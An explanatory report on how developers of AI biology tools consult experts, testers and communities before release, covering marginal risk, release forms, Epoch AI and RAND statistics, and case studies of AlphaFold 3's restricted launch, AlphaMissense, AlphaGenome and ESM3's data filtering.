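# Consulting experts and communities before releasing AI biology tools: advisory boards, trusted testers and whether they reduce risk

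## What are AI biology tools, and why ask outsiders before releasing one?

AI biology tools are computer systems trained on biological data or specialised for biological research. They predict the shapes of proteins, propose drug molecules, read and write DNA sequences, or help a scientist plan an experiment. University laboratories build most of them, companies build many of the best known, and a large share are free for anyone to use. Some could also help someone who wants to do harm, so a few developers consult people outside their own team before they release a tool. Those people may be specialists in biosecurity (preventing the deliberate misuse of biology), biosafety (preventing accidents with biological material) or bioethics, scientists who will use the tool, or members of the public.

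### What the tools do

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes the chain and returns the predicted shape, so a chemist can see where a drug might attach. Protein design tools do the reverse, proposing a chain to fit a shape or function the user specifies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of ESM3, a model that generated a working fluorescent protein, a glowing marker biologists use to follow what happens inside cells. Its amino acid sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. Small-molecule tools propose compounds that bind to a target protein, often an early step towards a medicine.

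Genome models, the best known of which is Evo 2, learn from DNA roughly as language models learn from text. A geneticist might use one to guess which of a patient's mutations deserve a closer look. Viral-vector tools redesign a virus's protein shell so that the virus can carry a gene therapy into the right cells. Immune-system models predict whether immune cells will recognise a fragment of a vaccine. Pathogen-property predictors use a genome sequence to score traits such as how likely an animal virus is to infect people, which helps a surveillance team decide which samples to examine first.

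Research assistants for biologists are a newer family. CRISPR-GPT, built on a language model, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. General-purpose large language models, which companies build for many tasks including biology, are at the edge of the category, and that edge is getting harder to draw. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, predicts in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that biologists will soon ask questions of AI agents, which will run many narrow biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

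### Dual use and marginal risk

Biologists call these tools dual use because much of what they do for medicine could also help someone prepare an attack. Nobody could tell the two uses apart by inspecting the tool. One dual-use function is predicting immune escape, which happens when a virus mutates and gets past the immunity people already have. Chan and colleagues recount that researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict such escape and to speed up work on vaccines. The *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project page from the American research institute RAND, mentions the same function, predicting mutations that may confer immune evasion, when it describes the tools of highest concern.

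In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) identify two sources of danger. The first is accurate prediction, which reduces the laboratory testing a project needs, whatever its purpose. The second is design ability, which could increase the maximum possible harm because it may lead to agents worse than any now known. When they wrote, no public record showed anyone using such a tool to cause harm. Three years later, Chan and colleagues reported that there was still no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish with experimental confirmation, though they think the barriers are shrinking.

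Marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and published information, is therefore a more useful basis for a release decision than whether a tool could contribute to harm, since a great deal of biology could. Studies of general-purpose models make this comparison by testing people with a model against people with only the internet. Chan and colleagues collect several, and the results differ by task. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. A randomised study of 153 people, using models from mid-2025, found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest progress on intermediate steps. On purely computer-based tasks, a 2026 study found novices with a language model 4.16 times more accurate than novices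 without one.

For specialised tools, the baseline is usually another tool. Six months after AlphaFold 3 appeared, it had an open competitor called Boltz-1, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026*, a survey by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Anyone who published a similar predictor after that added less risk than the first team to do so. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but when a whole field relies on it, each developer can truthfully say that its tool adds little risk beyond the previous one, while the small increases add up. To estimate the added risk, a developer also has to know what a malicious user already has and still lacks, which protein engineers do not learn in the course of their work.

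### Why advice is worth more before an irreversible release

A developer can release a finished tool in several ways. With open weights, it publishes the model's learned parameters for users to download and run on their own machines. With API access, the model stays on the developer's or a host's servers and users send requests to it, so the developer can monitor requests and cut off users. Staged release starts with a small group and widens in steps, and the developer can stop between steps. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* describes a continuum between open-source and closed models, and real tools fall at many points along it.

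What matters most here is whether the developer can undo the release, because the harder that is, the more of the value of outside advice lies before the release date. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation of RAND Europe's work, says that nobody can recall an open-source tool, or effectively restrict it, after release. Suppose a virologist notices, a month after launch, that a tool does something worrying which its makers had not expected. If the tool runs behind an API, the makers can switch that function off the same afternoon, after one month of exposure. If the weights are public, the makers can use the warning when they build their next model, but they can do nothing about the copies already on other people's computers. If the virologist had warned them a month before launch, they could have acted on the warning in either case.

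Developers also build new models from released ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 and found that 253 were made by training an existing model further. One family of protein models, ESM-2, is the base of 58. If an expert finds a fault only after a model's release, it may already be present in dozens of models built by people the original team has never met.

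Keeping a model on a server does not make its release fully reversible either. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open protein-folding model, would have cost about US$10,000 at September 2023 prices. When a model is that cheap to rebuild, a paper explaining the method provides much of what others need to do so, and the developer cannot undo this by later restricting the server. The share of models with open weights therefore understates how much developers have released. In Epoch AI's figures, developers released open weights for about 23% of the models, but they published the code needed to run the model for 58% and shared the training data for 46%. Only 3.8% were available through an API alone.

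However, free access to code, data and methods lets other scientists reproduce and check results, and Moulange and colleagues, who want more safeguards, call it the engine of modern science. Delaying a release also keeps the tool from laboratories that would have used it in the meantime. Seeking advice before release is worthwhile when it could plausibly change the decision, and for a tool that predicts the solubility of industrial enzymes, it probably could not.

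### What outsiders know, and which outsiders know it

One reason to ask outsiders is that they know about threats. Moulange and colleagues say a principal challenge is working out which properties of a tool go with risk, and Chan and colleagues show why this takes specialist knowledge. A lone attacker mainly gains information from AI and is still limited by practical skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put the same information to use. An insider at a legitimate laboratory may already have passed the identity checks meant to stop attackers. A developer therefore needs to hear from virologists, biosecurity analysts, or officials who follow real weapons programmes. These experts can also tell a developer to worry less. Designing a working protein, producing a genome-length sequence and making a viable organism are separate achievements, and a viable organism is not necessarily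 dangerous. Someone who knows which steps are hard may well advise open release.

Developers should also ask prospective users, who know what the tool is for. A common safeguard, for example, is to leave data on human viruses out of a model's training set. This does not affect a plant breeder, but it may remove a vaccine design group's reason for using the model at all, and a biosecurity analyst is unlikely to notice. The users consulted should be working scientists from several fields, preferably including some from small laboratories, who will use the tool in ways its makers did not plan for.

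The remaining reason is legitimacy. If releasing a tool puts strangers at risk, they have some claim to a say in the decision, or at least to know that it did not rest with people whose careers depend on publishing. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article on governance, welcomed a pledge by developers of biological models to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It also called such pledges necessary but insufficient, since society does not rely on scientists' voluntary ethical agreements alone. People consulted for the sake of legitimacy should be independent of the developer and answer to somebody else. Public-health bodies, ethicists and representatives of those who would bear the harm can fill this role without exceptional technical skill.

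One group can rarely do all of this, because the requirements conflict. A threat specialist who works under a confidentiality agreement may give excellent advice but add almost no legitimacy to the decision, since outsiders can't check what the advice was. An open forum lets the public see and take part in the discussion, but that makes it unsuitable for discussing how a particular model might be misused. Epoch AI faced a version of this problem with its database. It withheld the information on safeguards from the public copy and offered it on request to people with a legitimate interest. So when a company says it "consulted experts", it is useful to ask which experts it consulted and what it asked them about.

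### The forms that consultation takes

Developers use a handful of arrangements, and public statements often run them together.

| Form | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | A few specialists, usually one at a time | The developer describes the tool and asks what could go wrong. The specialist may never use it. |
| Red-teaming | Testers with the skill to attack the system | They deliberately try to make the tool produce harmful results, so that the developer can find faults before release. |
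| External advisory board | A standing group from outside the developer | It meets repeatedly and can follow a line of tools over several releases. |
| Trusted-tester programme | Selected early users | They try the tool in their own work and report back before a wider release. |
| Managed access | Every user who meets set criteria | The developer checks who the users are or what they want the tool for, and keeps the limits in place. |
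| Community consultation | Prospective users, a research field or affected publics | The developer seeks views through forums, workshops or discussions. |

A developer can interview experts for their opinions on what a tool might do, or gather evidence through red-teaming, in which people try to misuse the tool. Interviews cost less and can take place before training, when the developer can still choose the data, whereas red-teaming needs a working model. Members of an advisory board can also ask what happened to last year's recommendation, which a specialist interviewed only once cannot do.

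Trusted-tester programmes and managed access look alike to applicants, who fill in a form and wait. But trusted testing is a temporary way to gather feedback, while managed access restricts who can use a tool for as long as the tool exists, and doesn't require the developer to ask users for their opinions. NTI's proposed framework for managed access consists of risk levels for tools, matching tiers of access, and practices for verifying that users are legitimate. Managed access is strictly a safeguard, and belongs among forms of consultation only because developers often design it with outside advice and because early access can turn into managed access.

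*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects some 10 to 20 examples of what makers of biological design tools and other AI models have said about biosecurity. Two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, released it in October 2025. It quotes each statement exactly and tags it by the kind of action described. "Expert engagement" means involving biosafety, bioethics and AI experts in development and review, for example through external advisory boards and qualitative interviews. Red-teaming falls under "evaluation for dual-use risk". "Community consultations" covers forums, discussions and dialogues with potential users or other stakeholders. Other tags record whether a developer acknowledged dual-use risk, filtered its training data, adopted a governance framework, made recommendations or published its test results. The repository lists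 identity checks on users in a separate column on access, along with open weights and open source, so it does not count managed access as a biosecurity action.

The boundaries between the repository's categories are loose. Shiying. H and ptnhean class the trusted-tester programme for Google's AI co-scientist, a research assistant, as community consultation because its purpose was to gather feedback from researchers who used the tool. That is defensible, but a hand-picked group of early users is very different from an affected public. Their other example of community consultation, a statement about AlphaFold 3, mostly mentions domain experts. Counting the repository's tags would therefore overstate public involvement. The repository is also a first draft based on what developers chose to say about themselves, so it is a better guide to the terms the field uses than to what developers do.

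### How often developers do it

The best source on how often developers take precautions is Epoch AI's database, which the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned. Of its 1,196 models, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, 2.3% had an evaluation of whether the model could perform a risky task, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools in which 3% had safeguards, so these figures are probably the right order of magnitude.

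The percentages make specialised tools look better assessed than they are. About 30 of the 1,196 models (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment. Frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose models, make up 60% of those, or about 18. That leaves about 12 biology-specific models out of more than a thousand, or roughly one in a hundred. The same calculation for evaluations gives about 28 models, 68% of them frontier language models, which leaves about nine others. Evo 2 and the AI co-scientist are among the few models outside the frontier group with both a risk assessment and an evaluation.

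Documented consultation is harder to count because Epoch AI has no separate category for it. Epoch AI counts talking to biosecurity experts as a form of risk assessment, along with threat modelling and written risk analysis, which a team can do without speaking to anyone. So some of the 12 may have involved no outsider. It counts tests of the model by external specialists as evaluations, so that category may include a few consultations too. About 3% of all models, some 36, report a risk assessment, an evaluation or both. Based on the figures above, at least 19 of these must be frontier language models, so at most about 17 biology-specific models can have documented expert advice of either kind. The true number is probably well below that. Epoch AI also has no separate category for consulting users or the public.

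To produce these numbers, Epoch AI staff searched three academic databases and collected roughly 34,000 candidate papers. One language model screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts, and another extracted details from the remaining papers. People reviewed only 72 "notable" models by hand, those with prominent creators, many citations or publication in a leading journal. The other 1,124 entries rely on AI annotation, though staff checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. That check should have removed most false reports of safeguards, but it would not catch safeguards that the language model missed.

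The instructions to the extracting model were also strict. A paper qualified if it described a formal assessment "in consultation with" named experts, but not if it only said that the team had consulted on biosecurity or that the benefits outweighed the risks. This rule is sensible because such sentences are easy to write, but a team that held a serious conversation and gave it half a line appears in the database as having done nothing. Conversations that a team didn't write about are missed altogether. Epoch AI also had to leave out papers that required individual purchase, and it can see little of what pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. Most of these gaps lower the count. But even if the true rate were three times the measured one, more than nine in ten biology-specific models would have been released without a risk assessment.

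That figure alone does not show that developers were careless. Protein engineering and small-molecule design models make up nearly half of the database, and many of them may do nothing that would interest an attacker. The worry is a tool with a dangerous function whose developers never asked about the risk, and an average over 1,196 models cannot show how common that is.

### Why university laboratories seldom ask

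Frontier language models come from a few rich companies, where assessment before release is now standard. Biology models come mostly from universities. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models, which is one reason the famous examples give too optimistic a picture. A company has safety staff, lawyers and a budget for outside testers, while an academic group that trains a protein model may consist of a professor and a few students with a grant that pays for computing and salaries. Moulange and colleagues observe that many developers of design tools lack both the funding and the expertise for measures available to large technology companies. Their example is cybersecurity, but the point applies at least as well to finding a biosecurity specialist, agreeing on confidentiality and waiting for an answer.

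Developers of biology tools also lack contacts, and a computational biologist may not know whom to call. When the White House wanted commitments from the makers of leading general-purpose models in 2023, it began with seven companies. Nobody could assemble the makers of biology tools so easily, because they are spread over academic and start-up laboratories around the world. Moulange and colleagues expected shared practices to emerge slowly, through conferences and collaborations such as RosettaCommons, a network of protein-modelling laboratories. Scientific custom also encourages researchers to share their tools, since the field checks its results by sharing code and data, and a group that holds back has to explain itself to colleagues.

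Some organisations are trying to make it easier for developers to get outside advice. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and that developers work with biosecurity experts on a tiered risk framework. RAND is building a calculator that will estimate risk from a model's characteristics and planned form of release, and point developers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate, but a group with no expert contacts could still use it as a first opinion and to see whether it needs a second.

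### How openly the most worrying tools circulate

Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), said that much of what drug companies build is proprietary and so already restricted. She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025, identified 1,107 tools, according to Chan and colleagues (Zakaria's later slides give 1,131). It assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail and rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

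Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Part of this result comes from the scoring. The index combines what a tool can do with how mature and available it is, so an open tool will tend to score worse than a closed tool with the same abilities. The figure therefore doesn't prove that dangerous tools are more open than others. Of all 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component.

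The index also assessed misuse-relevant capability and accessibility separately and found no correlation between them, a finding that avoids the circularity. If developers routinely sought advice about threats and acted on it, more capable tools should be harder to get on average. Advisers may sometimes have had good reasons to recommend releasing a capable tool openly, and 57 tools is a small sample for detecting a weak tendency. But a simpler explanation, which fits what Epoch AI found in the papers, is that developers of most of these tools followed habit and the field's customs when releasing them and did not consult outsiders. Eight tools rated Red are already open, so advice can now affect only their successors.

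## What did the AlphaFold consultations decide?

Developers usually release AI biology tools without seeking advice, but AlphaFold 3 was an exception. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, launched it on 8 May 2024. Google DeepMind had consulted more than 50 outside experts over the life of the AlphaFold project. On the day of the launch, it published an account of its biosecurity reasoning, in which it cited their advice in concluding that the model was safe to release. The account does not connect this advice to how the model was released, and the companies loosened the terms only after other scientists protested.

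### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 and released it in 2021 with code and a model that anyone could download. It then worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put 200 million predicted structures into a free database. Until then, biologists had relied mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 structures determined by experiment. Griffin, Howard and colleagues, in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, date the company's biosecurity work to 2020, when few people discussed the subject. They give no separate account of what advisers said about AlphaFold 2. The public record shows little more than that the company consulted outsiders and then released the model openly.

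For AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with the model's builders and outside experts on what the company calls an ethics and safety assessment. They listed possible risks and benefits and considered how likely and how large each was. The Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release. Unlike an external advisory board, the council is part of the company. It had worked with the company's researchers since before AlphaFold's first release, so it probably knew the project well. Griffin and colleagues don't say whether the council could have stopped the launch. Google DeepMind now has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026).

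Some of the 50 experts may have advised only on an earlier AlphaFold model, which could not predict how proteins interact with DNA or drugs. Griffin and colleagues count them over the whole AlphaFold development cycle and give their fields as ranging from DNA synthesis to virology to national security. The launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024), also refers to successive AlphaFold models, and mentions some specialist third parties in addition to the 50. The company says it wanted their views on benefits and risks, which sounds like interviews. It is unclear from either account whether any of them tried AlphaFold 3 before the launch.

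### No material increase compared with what?

Griffin and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 3 can be safely released and "does not lead to a material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure predictors. To support this claim about marginal risk, they compared the model with other AI biology tools and with the Protein Data Bank, which already holds structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. They also stress that AlphaFold only predicts the shape of molecules the user already has in mind and cannot design a new protein, although they accept that the AlphaFold breakthrough helped the makers of design tools. In a report for Fortune, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*, Kahn (2024) adds that a user still needs a fairly good understanding of biology, and a laboratory to make anything the model predicts.

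This argument seems sound for the structures of single proteins. It is harder to assess for interactions between molecules, where AlphaFold 3 was not equivalent to its competitors. The companies announced on the same day that it surpassed every existing system at predicting these interactions. Kahn reports that in the companies' own tests it accurately predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software. For interactions with DNA, the figures were 65% and 28%.

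Both claims can still be true if the extra accuracy helps drug designers a lot but attackers very little. A virologist or a toxicologist could judge that, and perhaps some of the 50 did, but Griffin and colleagues don't make this argument. They also don't name the tools or tasks they used for comparison. AlphaFold 2 was presumably one of the tools. If so, Google DeepMind's earlier open release had lowered the added risk of its next model.

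John Jumper, who leads the company's protein structure team, gave Kahn a different version of the conclusion, saying the companies had found that the benefits to science far outweighed any marginal risk of helping someone make a bioweapon. The written conclusion is only about risk, and someone could refute it by showing that AlphaFold 3 helps an attacker do something other tools do not. Jumper's version would still hold if that help was small and the benefits were large. It also requires someone to decide how much benefit makes up for how much danger, which biosecurity specialists have no special authority to do.

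Griffin and colleagues also use the word "biosecurity" more broadly than is usual here, to include protection against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate misuse. On their definition, medical research counts as a biosecurity benefit. They cite an Oxford group that used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a malaria protein, a promising ingredient for a vaccine. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't make misuse less likely, though readers who have the narrower meaning in mind could easily think it does.

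### What Google DeepMind did not publish

Griffin and colleagues don't name any of the experts or reproduce the questions the company asked them. They don't say whether any of them had doubts, advised against the release or preferred a different form of it. They also don't describe any change to the model or the launch that the team made at an adviser's request.

Some of these omissions are easy to defend. A national-security specialist may only be able to speak anonymously, and a detailed list of worrying uses could help someone who wants to do harm. But without taking either risk, the company could have said how many experts objected, why they objected in general terms, and how the team responded. An outsider can't tell whether the 50 experts agreed or were evenly split, or whether the consultation changed the release. The account also comes from people with a stake in the matter. Its eight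 authors include Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at the company.

Still, most developers of biology tools publish nothing about risk, while Google DeepMind described the steps it took and stated a conclusion that others can dispute.

### The screening trial on AlphaFold Server

The launch included one visible safeguard. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research. Griffin and colleagues announced that the server would block a small number of viral protein sequences, much as DNA synthesis companies screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. The team said it would take steps to minimise false positives, or harmless requests blocked by mistake. In the paper, they did not list the blocked sequences or explain how they chose them.

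The developers presented the block as an experiment to learn how screening might work for later, more powerful models. By their own reasoning, AlphaFold 3 was safe without it. They invited feedback and hoped to share the lessons, so the trial should be judged by what others could learn from it. A useful report would include how many requests the filter stopped, how many of those came from scientists with a good reason, and how often the filter missed something it should have caught. The number of scientists' requests wrongly stopped matters most to vaccine researchers, who are among the people most likely to submit viral proteins. Two years later, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) described the company's work on preventing misuse but did not mention the trial.

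The filter's reach also shrank in November 2024, when Google DeepMind began giving academics copies of the model to run on their own computers.

### Why restrict a tool judged safe?

Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights on the day it called the model safe to release. It offered access through a server that allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. The company may have meant only that release through the server was safe, since Griffin and colleagues describe that launch and don't discuss downloadable weights separately. But their main argument, that similar tools were already available, doesn't depend on the server's limits, so if it is sound, it applies at least roughly to releasing the weights too.

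Most of the evidence that biosecurity was the reason comes from Nature, which published the AlphaFold 3 paper. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal weighs many factors when deciding whether authors must share data and code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. Johnson, a doctoral student who works on protein engineering, took her to be suggesting that it had. His opinion article, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024), also noted that Google DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. The screening trial slightly supports the biosecurity explanation, because the company could not have run it on weights that people had downloaded.

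The commercial explanation has better support, because the company gave it. In an interview with Nature's news team, which Johnson quotes, Kohli said the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The restrictions fit this explanation, since users couldn't enter their own drug-like molecules and the licence ruled out commercial work. Preventing misuse would be little reason to keep out drug companies while admitting non-commercial users from anywhere in the world. Isomorphic was meanwhile using the model in its own projects and had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

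In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design engine called IsoDDE, which it claims more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins bind to small molecules. The company kept IsoDDE proprietary and, as Scientific American reported, revealed little about how to achieve similar results. If commercial interest was enough to keep IsoDDE private, it could easily account for the milder limits on AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

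Nature's editors allowed the paper to appear without code, but their decision doesn't explain why the company wanted to withhold it. The journal's rules, as Johnson quotes them, require authors to make code promptly available "without undue qualifications". The editors instead accepted pseudocode, which describes an algorithm's steps but won't run on a computer. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper, asked for the code repeatedly and never received it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN, and then didn't get to review the revised paper before it came out.

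Nature defended the decision in an editorial on 22 May, arguing that journals should work with company scientists because private companies fund most of the world's research and much of that work never goes through peer review. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that the journal seemed to apply a double standard, since it expects academics to share their source code. The editors could have refused to publish the paper unless Google DeepMind released its code.

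Most likely, Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 largely to protect Isomorphic's business and Nature allowed it. The safety consultation may have influenced the server somewhat, but there is no public evidence that it determined how open the model would be.

### The open letter and the academic release

Structural biologists began protesting within an hour of publication, when emails were already "flying" between them, according to Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, who spoke to GEN. She and nine other scientists, including Dunbrack and Beltrao, submitted a letter to Nature's editors on 14 May. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they objected that the limit of ten predictions a day kept other scientists from checking the paper's broad claims or using the model at scale. Nobody outside could test one of the paper's central claims,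 about new drug-like molecules, because the server didn't accept such molecules. The scientists expected that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. They did not discuss biosecurity in the letter.

Dunbrack told GEN that researchers who develop new methods lost most, because they need to run far more predictions than the server allowed. A cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could still get an answer from a few jobs. AlQuraishi added that scientists had learned a great deal about when AlphaFold 2 fails by studying the model itself, which they could not do for AlphaFold 3 without the weights. Such outside scrutiny is useful for safety as well as for science.

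After more than 500 people had signed, the companies announced on X that they would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. The company also raised the server's daily limit to 20. Johnson welcomed the promise to release the model but noted that a post on X isn't binding. The number of signatures passed 1,000 by the end of May.

The company kept its promise on 11 November 2024, about six months after the launch, when it released the code and weights for academic use. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Goddard (2024) put the wait for approval at two to three days in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, a message to a mailing list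 at the University of California, San Francisco. Requiring approval in this way is a loose form of managed access, since each approved laboratory runs its own copy.

Google DeepMind said in its note on the November release that the purpose was to help advance research, and it mentioned no new safety assessment. The company may already have intended to share the model eventually, but it made the promise after the protest, and Nature's reporters described the promise as a swift reversal. The outsiders who visibly changed the terms of release were prospective users who objected in public. If Google DeepMind had shown the planned terms to more of them beforehand, it would probably have heard the same objections in private.

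### How long the restriction lasted

Other teams began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 before the official code was released. AlQuraishi's group had started working from the published pseudocode by the time GEN covered the dispute. On 6 June 2024, Callaway reported in Nature that researchers were aiming to create fully accessible versions (*Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*). By 11 November, several companies had developed open-source tools based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI's summary of Nature's coverage, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024). Boltz-1, an open competitor, appeared around the same time, six months after AlphaFold 3 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

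OpenFold3, another open reproduction, took longer. On 1 October 2025, before the model's official release, the Berlin company Apheris announced that five drug companies would train it together on their private data, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

The restriction on AlphaFold 3 therefore delayed general access to this kind of model by about six months at most. The rebuilt versions were not necessarily as accurate as the original, so Google DeepMind may have kept some advantage for longer. But the developers who rebuilt the model had no obligation to copy Google DeepMind's safeguards, including the block on viral sequences.

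Six months is probably near the short end of the delay a developer should expect. AlphaFold 3 was famous, and more than a thousand scientists had signed a letter asking for it. Companies had an extra reason to pay for a substitute, because Google DeepMind's terms excluded them both before and after November. A specialised model that interests only a few virologists might not be rebuilt for years. But early efforts to rebuild AlphaFold 3 succeeded without the official code, so withholding the weights of a popular tool with a published method is best thought of as a delay. The delay is useful if the developer or others use the time to, for instance, test the model or improve the screening of DNA orders.

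### AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome

Google DeepMind did restrict AlphaMissense, a model it released in September 2023, on safety grounds. The model predicts which small changes in human proteins are likely to cause disease, and doctors could use it to study rare genetic disorders. Johnson reports that the company published the source code but held back parts of the model, in effect the trained weights, to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Citing MIT Technology Review, he adds that the company's responsible AI team and an outside biosafety expert, whom the company did not name, assessed the decision.

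According to the public record, the company consulted one outside expert about AlphaMissense and restricted it for a safety reason, but consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold 3 and restricted it for a commercial one. The number of people a company consults is evidently a poor guide to whether safety advice shaped the release. Even for AlphaMissense, it is unclear whether the expert proposed the restriction or merely agreed to it. Johnson also doesn't explain which applications worried the company.

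Johnson thinks Nature should have required the AlphaMissense arrangement for AlphaFold 3. He compares it to handing over a recipe instead of a baked cake. Other scientists could inspect the code and, with a lot of work, reproduce the model, while someone with bad intentions could not do so quickly. The arrangement would have met several of the letter's complaints, including the one about peer review. But it works as a safeguard only until a capable group reproduces the model and publishes it, because nobody else then has to rebuild it. The rebuilding of AlphaFold 3 suggests that this can happen fast when enough people want the tool.

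Google DeepMind says in its 2026 statement that it is exploring whether AlphaGenome, a newer model that predicts how DNA sequences function, could help detect and characterise pathogens from their genetic sequences. That would be valuable for disease surveillance, but it is also close to the kind of prediction that makes biosecurity analysts cautious. The company doesn't say in the statement which outside experts, if any, assessed AlphaGenome before its release, or what they recommended.

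### Does the 2026 bioresilience statement disclose more?

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published that statement on 16 July 2026. They use "bioresilience" to mean both preventing misuse of their models and helping governments and scientists detect and respond to outbreaks. They report more than 15 partnerships with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous 12 months. They say in-house biologists and security experts work with external partners on threat modelling, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring for models such as Gemini, Google DeepMind's general-purpose language model.

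The statement doesn't name the partners. According to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026), a longer accompanying update names a few: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, the UK AI Security Institute, the Francis Crick Institute in London and CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. This is more than the 2024 paper disclosed about the people it relied on, but the names come up largely in connection with outbreak response. Livermore, for example, is a user of the tool, with plans to design antibodies with AlphaFold 3 that work against a whole family of viruses. The update also gives more detail about methods, including expert red-teaming and randomised trials of whether Gemini helps people overcome obstacles that now stop attackers.

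Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level if the company lacked appropriate mitigations. She added that no model had reached that level, citing evaluations that Google runs itself. The 2024 paper contained no such rule for stopping a launch. Axios also reports that the company is widening access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, and that its safety framework classes this as a "low-risk" restricted release.

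The 2026 statement is less informative about specialised biology tools than the AlphaFold 3 paper. In 2024 the company reported how many experts it consulted, their fields, the order of the reviews and a conclusion about one named model. In 2026 it listed AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and IsoDDE as tools that could help against disease, but gave no comparable assessment of any of them. It did not identify any release that a partner's advice had changed, or say whether any partner could examine a biology model before launch and advise against releasing it.

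## What did experts change in ESM3 and Evo 2?

The company EvolutionaryScale left pathogen-related data out of the training of its protein model ESM3, and the non-profit Arc Institute did the same with its genome model Evo 2. Both models are worse on viruses as a result, and outsiders can test this because the developers published the weights. It is harder to show that expert advice led the developers to leave the data out. EvolutionaryScale named no outside adviser when it announced ESM3. Arc credited one of Evo 2's co-authors and her laboratory with help but did not say what they advised.

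### ESM3

ESM3 handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together, so a scientist can specify part of a protein and have the model propose the rest. EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement, *ESM3*, describes a framework for responsible development. The company says it drew on its staff's experience as scientists, on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, and on newer proposals from researchers in biological design. It promised to communicate risks, evaluate its models before public deployment and adopt precautions. It also promised to work with people in government, policy and civil society "to keep them informed", a weaker commitment than asking for their advice.

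The announcement doesn't name any experts, date any consultation or describe any specific concern that someone raised. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes more clearly what the company removed. The developers took data related to viruses out of the training set for the open version, along with some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of select agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the function decoder, the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The government list is the only visible way that expert judgement influenced ESM3. Specialists drew it up to regulate who may hold dangerous organisms, and any developer can look it up without consulting them.

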